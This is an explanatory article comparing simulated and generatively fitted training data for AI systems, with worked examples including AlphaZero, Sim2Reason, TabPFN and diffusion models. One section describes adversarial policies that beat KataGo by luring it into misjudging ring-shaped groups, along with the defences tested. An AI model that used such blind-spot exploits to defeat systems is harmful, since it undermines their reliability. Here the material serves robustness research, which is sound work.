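# Simulated and statistically generated training data: when each can be trusted

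## What simulated and statistically generated data are

Synthetic data is data generated by a computer program rather than recorded from the world. Developers train AI systems on it when real data is scarce, costly, private or dangerous to collect. There are two main kinds. Simulated data comes from running explicit rules or physical equations, as in a flight simulator. Statistically generated data comes from a generative model, such as an image generator, which learns the patterns in a set of real samples and then produces new samples with the same patterns. The two kinds tend to go wrong in different ways, so developers need different reasons to trust each.

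### Training data, labels and distributions

Most AI systems learn from examples. In supervised learning, which is very common, each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the system should give. The input might be a photograph of a machined part, and the label an outline around each scratch. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels, in the hope that it will also do well on inputs outside the training set. A robot or game-playing program often learns instead from sequences of situations, actions and consequences. The rule it learns for choosing its next action is called its policy.

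Labels are often the expensive part because someone has to draw the outlines, and there are some labels that no human annotator can provide. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) discusses strawberry-picking robots, which need each fruit's position and orientation in three dimensions. Nobody can mark these exactly on a photograph.

A distribution describes how often each possible example occurs. One curve can describe the distribution of a single measurement, such as adult height. For patient records, the distribution must also describe how entries such as age, sex and diagnosis depend on one another. For photographs, it must cover every combination of pixels that a camera might produce, and nobody can write that down. A dataset is a finite sample from a distribution. A system trained on that sample usually copes with new inputs from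 the same distribution and is less predictable on inputs from a different one. For example, a scratch detector trained only on photographs of parts under one lamp may fail under another.

### How a simulator produces data

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes three steps for producing training data by simulation: someone models a phenomenon, a program runs the model, and the record of the run (the "simulation trace") becomes the data.

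A simulation starts with rules. They may be physical laws, such as the conservation of mass and energy for air flowing around a car body. They may also be a sequence of events on a production line, or rules of behavior for each simulated person in a crowd moving through a building. For images, they are the rules of computer graphics, which determine how a scene with given surfaces and lights looks from a given camera position.

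Next the author sets the parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and the brightness of the lamps. Elementary equations always give the same result from the same starting conditions, but training needs some diversity, as Liu and David note. Authors therefore add randomness to the model, often by drawing the starting conditions and some of the parameters at random for each run.

Then the program runs. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, divide each step of a robot simulator into two parts, both of which may involve chance:

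- P(next state | state, action), which gives the next state of the simulated world from its present state and the robot's action
- O(observation | state), which gives what the robot's sensors would report in that state

A complete dataset needs two more components, a rule for choosing each run's starting state and a test for whether the run succeeded. Any of the four can introduce errors. For example, the physics may be fine while the camera model leaves out blur, or the success test may pass a part that reached the right depth but would not stay put in a real fixture.

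The last step is recording the data, and labeling it takes almost no extra work. Sinha and colleagues describe ScratchSim, a program that makes training images for finding scratches on industrial parts. It takes a computer-aided design model of the part, adds scratches with randomly drawn parameters, gives the surface a realistic material and renders the result in varied surroundings. Because the program placed the scratch, it can output the outline without anyone having to find it. A simulator can also record quantities that a robot in use could not observe directly, such as the contact force at every instant. It can also return to a saved state and try a different action, which is rarely possible in the physical world.

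These labels are exact by construction, but they describe only the simulated scene, which may not resemble anything real. In *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, Vanin, Hagar and Glazier (2026) favour simulated tissue as a source of training data for medicine, but insist that the output is credible only after validation of the underlying model and tests against independent real data.

### How a generative model produces data

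The second route starts with collecting real data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes a modeler who has a finite number of samples from a distribution, p, whose formula is unknown. Without the formula, the modeler can't draw more samples from p directly, so they take a flexible model, now usually a neural network, that defines its own distribution, q, and adjust the model's parameters until q is as close to p as possible.

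Closeness needs a measure. A standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over real data of

log p(x) − log q(x).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. It includes the unknown p, but the term log p(x) does not change when the author adjusts the model. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the average of log q(x), which the author can estimate from the available samples. By this measure, the best model is the one that makes the observed data most probable. For a single yes-or-no entry, if 30 of 100 real patients smoke, the fitted probability of smoking is 0.3.

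In theory, the divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that really occurs. In practice, modelers compute the average over the samples, so they penalize q only for omitting things the samples contain. If none of the 100 patients has a certain rare disease, the fitted model can give it zero probability without penalty, and will then never produce a patient who has it.

Some generative models reach the same goal by other methods. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces samples while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development* (Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the work has two phases, whatever the method. Training first fits the parameters to observed data. The parameters then stay fixed, and the model can generate as many new samples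 as desired.

Models differ in how much of the real data's structure they reproduce. Goncalves, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data*, compared several kinds on a registry of more than 360,000 cancer cases. Their simplest baseline draws each entry of a record separately, at the frequency found in the real data. Each column matches the real data, but the relationships between columns are lost, so the model can generate a record of a woman with prostate cancer. A more complex model, the Bayesian network, learns which entries depend on which. The version in the study lets each entry depend directly on at most one other, so it can still miss patterns that involve three or more entries.

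A model that generates a table of records generates the label as another column. Labels are harder to produce for images. Sinha and colleagues describe SynSur, a system that adapts an existing image generator to a small set of photographs of real defects and then paints new defects into photographs of flawless parts. It produced 420 annotated images in roughly eight hours on a graphics processor. The texture and the camera's characteristics came from the real photographs, so nobody had to model them. But the generator does not output the outline of each defect, so a second model had to find it afterwards. The second model was reliable for small pits but failed on thin, faint scratches, so the labels were approximate for defects that a human annotator would also have struggled to outline.

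### Names in the literature

Terms vary by field. McDuff, Curran and Kadambi (2023), in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, distinguish physical models, statistical models and hybrids of the two. The cardiology paper *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* also uses the terms "physical" and "statistical". Many other medical papers follow Goncalves and colleagues in calling the methods "process-driven" and "data-driven". Selvarajoo and Maurer-Stroh (2024), in *Towards multi-omics synthetic data integration*, use that pair for cell biology, and Warmenhoven, Impellizzeri and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Sharing and Exploration in High-Performance Sport*, use it for athletes' training records. *Physical AI* uses the terms "simulated" and "generated" data.

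The pairs mostly match, but some cases are hard to classify. Goncalves and colleagues list Synthea, a program that writes fictional patient histories, as a simulator, while *Validating methods for inferring co-occurring diseases* classes it as a data-driven generator. A world model predicts what follows an action, as a simulator does, but it counts as a generative model because its predictions come from fitting recordings rather than from rules someone wrote.

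The word "synthetic" can mislead. Pasculli and colleagues adopt the US Food and Drug Administration's definition, which covers artificial data from both statistical modelling and computer simulation. They also found clinical papers that use "synthetic control arm" for a comparison group of real patients from earlier trials or hospital records, even though such a group contains no synthetic data in the sense used here.

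### When each kind is real enough

An and Cockrell (2023), in *Generating synthetic multidimensional molecular time series data for machine learning*, state that simulated data can count as "real enough" when the simulation rests firmly on natural laws or known rules. Games are the clearest case. The rules of chess fully define the world in which a chess program operates, so a simulator that follows them leaves nothing out.

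Statistical generation needs enough real data either to estimate the distribution reliably or to train a neural network to reproduce it, which includes distinguishing the data's stable features from noise. An and Cockrell think that images best meet this requirement because there are vast libraries of annotated pictures, and that molecular measurements taken from patients over time meet neither condition.

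The criterion is a good starting point because it requires knowledge of the mechanism for simulated data but a supply of samples for statistically generated data. Both requirements need to be more precise, though. A simulation based on sound laws can still be wrong if its author enters the wrong friction coefficient or leaves out a force. *The Synthetic Mirror* (2025) therefore claims high fidelity only where the simulation's author both understands the process well and models it accurately.

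How much data is enough depends on how much there is to learn. A record with ten yes-or-no entries can take 1,024 different forms, and one with thirty can take more than a billion. *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation*, a study of electronic health records, found the largest deviations from real data in its smallest dataset and the closest match in a very large one. That fits An and Cockrell's condition, although datasets differ in more than size.

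A larger sample also does not correct for skew. A million records from one hospital may describe another hospital's patients badly, even if they describe its own very precisely. This is the typical fault of statistically generated data. McDuff and colleagues find that statistical models capture the observed distribution faithfully more often than physical models do, but add that this is a strength only if the training data is representative. Selvarajoo and Maurer-Stroh mention that fitted models pick up the general pattern of the majority but do not easily reproduce the outliers, which may be what a researcher cares about.

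The typical fault of simulated data is that the rules omit something, which McDuff and colleagues call model mismatch. Liu and David list factors that simulators often ignore, such as friction, air resistance, changes in lighting and sensor delays. Unnoticed omissions are more dangerous than known ones, because an author who knows about an omission can restrict the use of the data accordingly.

Errors in a simulator are usually easier to fix than errors in a learned model. *Physical AI* traces most errors in a physics engine to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a setting of the numerical solver, whereas an error in a learned model is spread across the network's weights. McDuff and colleagues give the example of a generative model that may produce very reasonable artificial pulse waves, but whose user may be unable to tell which of its parameters controls the variation in heart rate.

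### Fidelity, coverage and usefulness

"Realistic" can mean several things, including fidelity, coverage and usefulness. Fidelity is how closely synthetic data matches real data from the same conditions. Coverage is how fully the training data includes the situations the trained system will encounter. Usefulness is how well a system trained on the data does its real task.

Fidelity has several levels. Goncalves and colleagues distinguish the fidelity of individual records from that of the population. No record should describe an impossible patient, and diagnoses should occur across the population at the right rates and in the right combinations. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes six layers between a synthetic dataset and its clinical value, the lowest of which is statistical similarity to real data.

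Faithful data can still leave gaps. Suppose a simulator of robot grasping restarts as soon as the object slips. Every recorded moment may be physically accurate, yet the data contains no examples of recovering from a slip, which a robot at work will need to do. Data can also cover a wide range of scenes and be of little help because every scene has the same flaw. *Physical AI* mentions a photorealistic cabinet with its hinge in the wrong place, which adds visual variety but gives a robot nothing to practise on.

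Usefulness depends on the task and on what other data the system has, so *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* measures it separately from fidelity. Sinha and colleagues report that adding SynSur's images to a full set of real photographs moderately improved the detection of pits. On a scratch-detection test where training on real photographs alone gave a score of 0.995 out of 1, adding SynSur's images lowered the score by 0.005.

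Warmenhoven and colleagues used seven methods to generate synthetic versions of the training and injury records of 34 professional footballers. All seven produced data that closely resembled the original overall, but the two simplest methods, which most closely followed the original study's analysis, came closest to reproducing its findings.

### An example: thrown balls

An invented example shows how these notions differ. A developer wants a system that uses the speed of a throw to predict how far a ball will fly. Every ball is thrown from ground level at 45 degrees. Without air, the distance would be v²/g, where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². In this example, real balls land 10% short of that distance at every speed.

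One colleague writes a simulator from the formula but forgets air resistance. Another measures many real throws, with speeds spread evenly between 8 and 12 m/s, and fits a straight line to them. The best fit for the distance in metres is roughly 1.835v − 9.05, where v is the speed in m/s. To generate data, the second colleague draws a speed from the measured range, reads the distance off the line and adds a little random scatter, which the table omits.

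| Speed | True distance | Simulator | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 5.9 m | 6.5 m (11% too far) | 5.6 m (4% short) |
| 10 m/s | 9.2 m | 10.2 m (11% too far) | 9.3 m (1% too far) |
| 12 m/s | 13.2 m | 14.7 m (11% too far) | 13.0 m (2% short) |
| 20 m/s | 36.7 m | 40.8 m (11% too far) | 27.6 m (25% short) |

Within the measured range, the line is clearly more accurate than the simulator, even though its author knows no physics. At 20 m/s, the simulator is much closer. Its formula correctly makes distance grow as the square of the speed, so leaving out the air causes the same 11% error at every speed. A straight line can follow that curve only over a short range. The line is more accurate than the simulator from about 7.3 to 15.2 m/s, which extends somewhat beyond the data on both sides, and less accurate outside that range. Below 4.9 m/s, it predicts a landing point behind the thrower.

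The line has higher fidelity where both apply, but the simulator has wider coverage. The line is therefore the better choice for a machine that tosses balls into a bin 9 m away, while the simulator is better for one that has to reach 35 m.

The example makes the simulator look more accurate than it would be for real throws. Air resistance shortens faster throws by a larger percentage, so a ball that lands 10% short at 10 m/s would land more than 10% short at 20 m/s, and the drag-free formula's error would be larger than the table shows. A simulator keeps its advantage outside the range of the data only if the effects its author left out are small there too.

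## The case for data generated from known rules

The drag-free simulator in the last example came within 11% of the right distance for a 20 m/s throw, although nobody had measured a throw near that speed. Its formula contained information that the measurements lacked. The main argument for simulated data is that a known rule determines what would happen even in cases nobody has recorded, including those too rare or dangerous to record.

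With a simulation, a developer gets exact labels and can change one condition, keep everything else the same and run the program again, which is seldom possible with real recordings. An error can also usually be traced to an assumption. Comparing the simulated throws with a few real ones would show that the simulated balls always fly too far, and the developer could then look for a missing force. The fitted line's error at 20 m/s gives no such clue, and the obvious remedy is to measure faster throws.

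This argument holds only as far as the rules are known. The rules of a game are fully known, but simulators of the human body rest on partial knowledge and simulators for robots rely on approximations.

### Learning from self-play

The rules that generate a chess program's training data also decide its matches because, as An and Cockrell remark, the game is the real world for its player. A robot trained in a simulator, by contrast, has to operate outside it and usually performs worse there.

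AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, showed in 2017 how far this can go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go, but no human games and no advice on strategy. At its core is a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability p for each possible move, and a value v, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The network's parameters start at random, so its first games are close to random play. Training then repeats a loop:

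1. Search. Before each move, the program tries out many lines of play from the current position, using the rules to work out where each move leads. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to positions with high values, and that it has tried less often. The share of the search that each move receives gives a second set of move probabilities, π.
2. Game result. The program uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, z, which is 1, 0 or −1.
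3. Training targets. Each position becomes an example with two labels, π and z. Training moves p towards π and v towards z, and the next games use the updated network.

For each position, training minimizes

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the moves a, θ stands for the network's parameters, and the last term, scaled by a constant c, discourages large parameter values. If the network gave a position the value 0.5 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25, a large error. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search gave it 60%, the second term pushes the network's probability towards 60%.

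David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, explains in a March 2026 Go Magic interview (*David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*) how a program can improve by copying itself. A network combined with search plays better than the network alone, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate. As the network improves, the combination gets stronger too.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 games to 40. During self-play, it discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings without being shown them.

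The short training times depended heavily on hardware. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games and only 64 to train the networks on those games. They also trained a separate network for each type of game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the method was general but produced networks specific to one game, so a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

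### Positions that self-play missed

Exact rules guarantee that every game in the training data is valid, but they don't determine which valid games the data includes. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, and in self-play the program trains only on the tiny fraction that its own move choices lead to.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for what this leaves out. Their target was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

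The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers fixed this by adding a hard-coded restriction on passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the restricted version. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group.

The second adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which was playing at a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

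The adversary nevertheless loses to human amateurs, and it beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges rings. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The method worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to win.

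According to Wu, KataGo's network judges whether a group of stones is safe by rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. Rings are very rare in self-play, so the network judges them by extrapolating from ordinary groups and gets them wrong, as the fitted line did in the thrown-ball example. A simulator may implement the rules perfectly, but the network is trained on only a sample of the games generated from them, and what it learns is reliable mainly where that sample is dense.

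### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers tried to fix this by adding the missing positions to the training data. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023 at a modest search setting. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that network, it won 47% of games against KataGo at a much higher search setting, using a slightly different ring.

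Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other's latest version. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained a new attacker against each finished system.

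| System under attack | Search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% |

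The rows differ in the amount of search as well as the defence, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but no system was safe. The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4% at 4,096.

The transformer also failed on rings, so the cause isn't the design of one particular type of network. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause, since an opponent with identical strength and habits gives a program little reason to explore. But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because the nine-round version had trained on a great many ring positions and still failed on rings of a new shape, which human players find no harder than the old ones.

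Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones as if it could capture one back, when the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule prohibits. So a rule can be present in both the simulator and the input without the network learning what follows from it in a particular position.

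In the March 2026 interview, Wu reports that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the once-misjudged positions correctly, thanks to examples people added by hand. Wu still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because size, shape and neighbouring groups combine in too many ways for anyone to list. Whether such data can be trusted depends a good deal on who chooses the situations, since self-play prepared KataGo extremely well for opponents who play good Go but badly for one searching for positions good players never reach.

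### Exam problems in mechanics

Outside games, textbook mechanics comes close to having complete rules. A problem about blocks, strings and pulleys describes an idealized world, so a simulator can ignore most real-world complications and still get the right answer.

Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, trained large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, on questions generated with a physics simulator. They argue that the internet has plenty of mathematics questions with answers but few in physics, while a simulator can produce as many as anyone wants. Their method, Sim2Reason, assembles a random scene from parts such as pulleys, wedges and springs, with rules for which parts can connect. The simulator, MuJoCo, runs the scene and records positions, velocities and forces. A program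 then turns the record into a question, such as the velocity of a certain block after three seconds. The language model tries to solve it, and training rewards answers within 5% of the simulator's value. The tolerance is needed because the simulator's arithmetic is approximate, so even these labels are not exact.

The ability to change one thing at a time was important because it exposed questions that look complicated but have a shortcut. For example, a model can get the right number by treating a block and the wedge beneath it as one object. Rewarding such answers would teach bad physics. The researchers reran each scene with one part removed or one joint glued, and discarded the question if the answer stayed the same, which removed about 15% of the questions. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 5.7% on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad before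 training, 7.1% after training on unfiltered questions and 13.2% after training on filtered ones. The answers were correct in both sets, so label accuracy alone would have brought little of the gain.

Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, had the best result, rising from 35.6% to 40.0%. The Olympiad test has only 77 problems, so the model solved just three or four more. That gain alone would be weak evidence, but all five models in the study improved, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

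It is less clear how the simulated questions compare with real ones. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 13.2% after training on about 1,000 simulated questions, 10.0% after training on DAPO-17K, a collection of 17,000 real problems, and 10.4% after training on a mixture of the two. But DAPO-17K contains mathematics and the test was in physics, so the comparison may show only that training on the tested subject works better than training on a related one. On a 32-billion-parameter model the advantage nearly vanished. Sim2Reason scored 25.2%, a model trained on DAPO's mathematics problems 24.7%, and one trained on another set of real mathematics problems 25.5%. The fairest comparison is with a version of Qwen3-30B trained on more than 5,000 real physics problems, which scored 38.6%, about one problem fewer than Sim2Reason's 40.0%. Simulated questions therefore did about as well as real ones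 here, with far less human labour.

It is also not entirely clear what the models learned. They improved on problems that the simulator could not generate, including one about a rocket leaving a planet near a star, which the 32-billion-parameter model solved in none of eight attempts before training and in four afterwards. The same model also improved on pure mathematics, from 78.4% to 82.8% on one standard test. Prabhudesai and colleagues see this as a sign of transferable reasoning. It also suggests that part of the physics gain came from general practice in careful calculation, which may not have required the simulator's physics.

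### Rules that need help from recordings

In computer graphics, unlike in a game, known rules cover only part of what must be simulated. The laws that govern how light reflects from skin are well known, but no law specifies what faces people have. For *Fake It Till You Make It* (2021), Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues at Microsoft therefore built a model of face shape from several hundred three-dimensional scans of real people. They combined random faces from the model with random expressions, hair, clothing and lighting, and rendered 100,000 images. They then trained networks on these images alone to find landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, and to outline the parts of a face. On real photographs, the networks were about as accurate as the best systems trained on real data.

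Human annotators place landmarks by their own conventions, for example along a jaw that is partly hidden, and these placements differ from the exact points on the three-dimensional model. The benchmark treats the human convention as correct, so the researchers needed a small amount of real labelled data to translate between the two before they could compare scores fairly.

Later work made more use of labels that people cannot supply. In 2022 the same group trained a network to locate more than 700 points on a face, many of them on smooth areas of cheek and forehead where an annotator would have no visible feature to mark. In 2025 Microsoft researchers extended the approach to whole people, training networks on rendered images to estimate depth and the orientation of surfaces. These networks matched the accuracy of much larger models.

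Simulating human movement depends even more on recordings, because physics rules out a hand passing through a box but permits many ways of lifting the box that no person would use. In *Policy-as-Data*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a generative model that animates people carrying and sitting on things. The usual training data is motion capture, which records actors' movements with special equipment. Motion capture is expensive, covers few objects and contains errors, such as hands that float beside an object or sink into it.

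Li and colleagues trained simulated figures to carry objects, sit on chairs and climb onto platforms, and recorded more than 4,400 sequences. They varied the objects' shapes and sizes, a form of the domain randomization common in robotics. The figures were rewarded for movement that a second network could not distinguish from real motion capture recordings. Another network, trained on such recordings, converted the simulated skeleton of 15 rigid parts into a detailed human body.

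In one experiment, they kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced part of the motion capture with simulated motion.

| Training data | Contact score (higher is better) | Joint-position error | Object-position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real | 0.67 | 15.3 cm | 12.5 cm |
| 30% simulated | 0.67 | 16.9 cm | 15.0 cm |
| 50% simulated | 0.67 | 17.0 cm | 14.9 cm |
| 80% simulated | 0.69 | 17.4 cm | 17.0 cm |

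The contact score measures how accurately the hands in the generated motion touch the object when they should. It improved slightly at 80%, while the joint-position error rose by 14% and the object-position error by 35%. Li and colleagues call the increase in joint error marginal, but the increase in object error is hard to describe that way. The improvement in contact is also uncertain, because all five contact measures in the 80% row are identical, to two decimals, to those the paper reports for a different model, trained on all the real data plus the simulated data. The match could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

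The position errors also need careful interpretation because they measure the distance from one actor's movement on one occasion. A model trained on less motion capture may produce a different movement that is just as natural. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to discard real recordings that already exist.

Adding simulated motion to the full real set worked better. On familiar objects, the joint error fell from 15.3 to 15.0 cm, although the object error still rose from 12.5 to 13.9 cm. On five objects not in the training data, the contact score rose from 0.64 to 0.68 and both errors fell slightly. This fits the case for rules fairly well, because the recordings showed how people move and the simulator added interactions with shapes the actors had never handled.

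### Rules for no world in particular

In all these examples, the simulator's author tried to imitate a particular part of the world. TabPFN, a system for making predictions from tables, was instead trained on data from millions of small, randomly generated programs, none of which represents anything real (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025).

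Each program is a network of causes and effects. The generator draws a random diagram in which some quantities influence others, and picks a random function for each influence, such as a smooth curve or a set of thresholds. To produce each row of a table, it feeds random numbers into the quantities that have no causes and calculates the rest. It then selects some quantities as columns and one as the answer to predict. It can also hide a common cause, add noise or delete entries to give the tables the usual defects of real ones.

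During training, TabPFN's neural network receives such a table with the answers missing from some rows and learns to predict them. After millions of tables, it has learned a general procedure for inferring a pattern from the rows it is given. A user can then supply a whole real table, such as one listing patients with known and unknown diagnoses, and the network predicts the missing entries in one pass, without further training.

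On real datasets with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN outperformed the established methods. For classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rivals did after four hours of tuning. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Its developers report that it beat XGBoost, a standard method, on every small or medium-sized classification dataset in their tests and on 87% of larger ones. However, they ran XGBoost with its default settings, and tuning usually improves its results.

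TabPFN achieves this result even though no single training table resembles a hospital's records. The training tables share a general form with real ones, in which some columns depend on others through a limited number of causes. The generator produces such variety that a real table's structure has a good chance of resembling one the network has seen. TabPFN thus depends on coverage, whereas AlphaZero depends on exact rules. Like KataGo, TabPFN is vulnerable to gaps in its training data, since a real table with a structure that the generator never produces could mislead it. Its developers found that further training on real tables improved the predictions, so the random programs had evidently left something out.

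## The case for data generated by models fitted to real samples

TabPFN's random programs left out something that real tables supplied. Advocates of fitted models expect any hand-written simulator to have a similar gap. Nobody has written rules for how every wet towel crumples or every batter spreads in a pan, but a few minutes of video can record both, and a generative model can learn from the video without anyone describing it.

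Advocates also argue that fitted models take less work to extend. A simulator's author has to build each new object, material and effect, and every addition makes the program harder to maintain. With a fitted model, a developer records the new situation and trains again. One production line may justify the work of building a simulator, but a robot for ordinary kitchens would need thousands of additions. Advocates expect fitted models to overtake simulators, much as neural networks trained on large photograph collections outperformed the rules for finding edges and shapes that computer vision engineers had spent decades writing.

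The variety in the data may also be more realistic. Domain randomization draws a simulator's settings from ranges its author picked, and some of the resulting combinations never occur in reality. A model fitted to samples from enough real kitchens should vary its scenes in roughly the ways that kitchens vary.

Fitted models should also improve as data and computation grow, and developers are relying heavily on this. *PointWorld*, a world model for robots, learned from about 2 million trajectories totalling 500 hours, some from real robots and some from simulators. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), which announces a model that generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, reports that performance rises with training computation, and the company expects this to continue. However, adding recordings helps only if they contain the situations that were missing, and robot recordings often don't.

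### Diffusion models

Many of today's image and video generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real samples, then makes new samples by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it.

1. Adding noise. The program takes a real image x₀, which is a list of pixel values, and draws a random number for each pixel from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. These numbers are the noise, ε. It then picks a step t, typically between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the two:

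   xₜ = √(āₜ) · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

The values āₜ make up the noise schedule, which the developer fixes in advance. They fall from nearly 1 at the first step, where the image is almost intact, to nearly 0 at the last step, where almost none of the image remains.

2. Training. A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number, and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(xₜ, t). Training minimizes the average, over many images, steps and draws of noise, of

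   L = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

   No annotator is necessary because the program added the noise and therefore knows the right answer.

3. Sampling. The program starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps. At each one it removes part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise, z, of a fixed size σₜ:

   xₜ₋₁ = [xₜ − (1 − aₜ) / √(1 − āₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)] / √(aₜ) + σₜ z

   Here aₜ is āₜ divided by āₜ₋₁. The last step adds no fresh noise, and its result is a new image.

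Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, the schedule gives āₜ = 0.64, and the noise drawn for that pixel is −0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. If the network estimates the noise at −0.4, the squared error is 0.01, and rearranging the mixing formula estimates the original pixel as (0.34 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.725.

To remove the noise from a pixel, the network has to use the surrounding pixels, so it can reach a low error only by learning what images look like. Sampling takes many steps because an estimate made from heavy noise is an average of all the images that might lie underneath. Removing all the noise at once would therefore produce a blur. Removing it gradually establishes the broad layout first and the texture later.

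The developer gets labelled samples by giving the network an extra input, c, which may be a class such as "leopard" or an encoded caption. During training, c is the real image's label, and during sampling, the developer chooses c, which becomes the new image's label. *ML-based approach to classification and generation of structured light propagation* (2026) describes this procedure for images of patterned light beams distorted by turbulence. The label is correct only if the generated image matches c. If the network produces a jaguar when c is "leopard", the training set gains a wrong label, and no step of the procedure catches it.

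Developers often strengthen the effect of c with a method called guidance. The network estimates the noise once with c and once without it, and the program multiplies the difference by a weight, w. At w = 1, guidance has no effect. Higher weights produce images that match the label more clearly but vary less, so they are better suited to illustration than to training sets.

### Adversarial networks and table generators

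A generative adversarial network produces an image in one pass instead of hundreds of steps. Its generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a sample. Its discriminator, D, outputs the probability that a sample is real. Training alternates between the two. It adjusts D to raise the average of

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))),

where x is a real sample, and adjusts G to lower it. The generator receives no real images as input and learns only from how changes in its output would change the discriminator's verdict. The known weakness is mode collapse: a generator can fool the discriminator by making a few kinds of sample very well and never producing the rest.

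Generative models need some adaptation for tables because one row may mix numbers and categories, such as an age, a postcode and a diagnosis. One approach rescales the numbers, turns each category into a set of yes-or-no columns, and trains an adversarial network or a diffusion model on the result. Another generates the row one entry at a time, drawing the age first, then the sex given the age, then the diagnosis given both. Language models can do this by writing the row out as text. The Bayesian network that Goncalves and colleagues tested was a restricted version of this entry-by-entry approach.

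### Generated images as training data

ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, was for years the standard test for image classifiers. Classifiers trained only on images from adversarial networks and other early generators scored well below those trained on its photographs, and adding even modest amounts of these images to the photographs reduced accuracy.

The turning point for diffusion models came with Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*. They started with Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and found that prompting it with class names alone gave very poor training data. Some names are ambiguous, such as "crane", and Imagen's usual high guidance weights reduced variety. So they fine-tuned Imagen on ImageNet's photographs and lowered the guidance weight to 1.25 in the first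 stage and 1.0, meaning no guidance, in the later ones. They then generated 1.2 million to 12 million images in the same class proportions as the real set.

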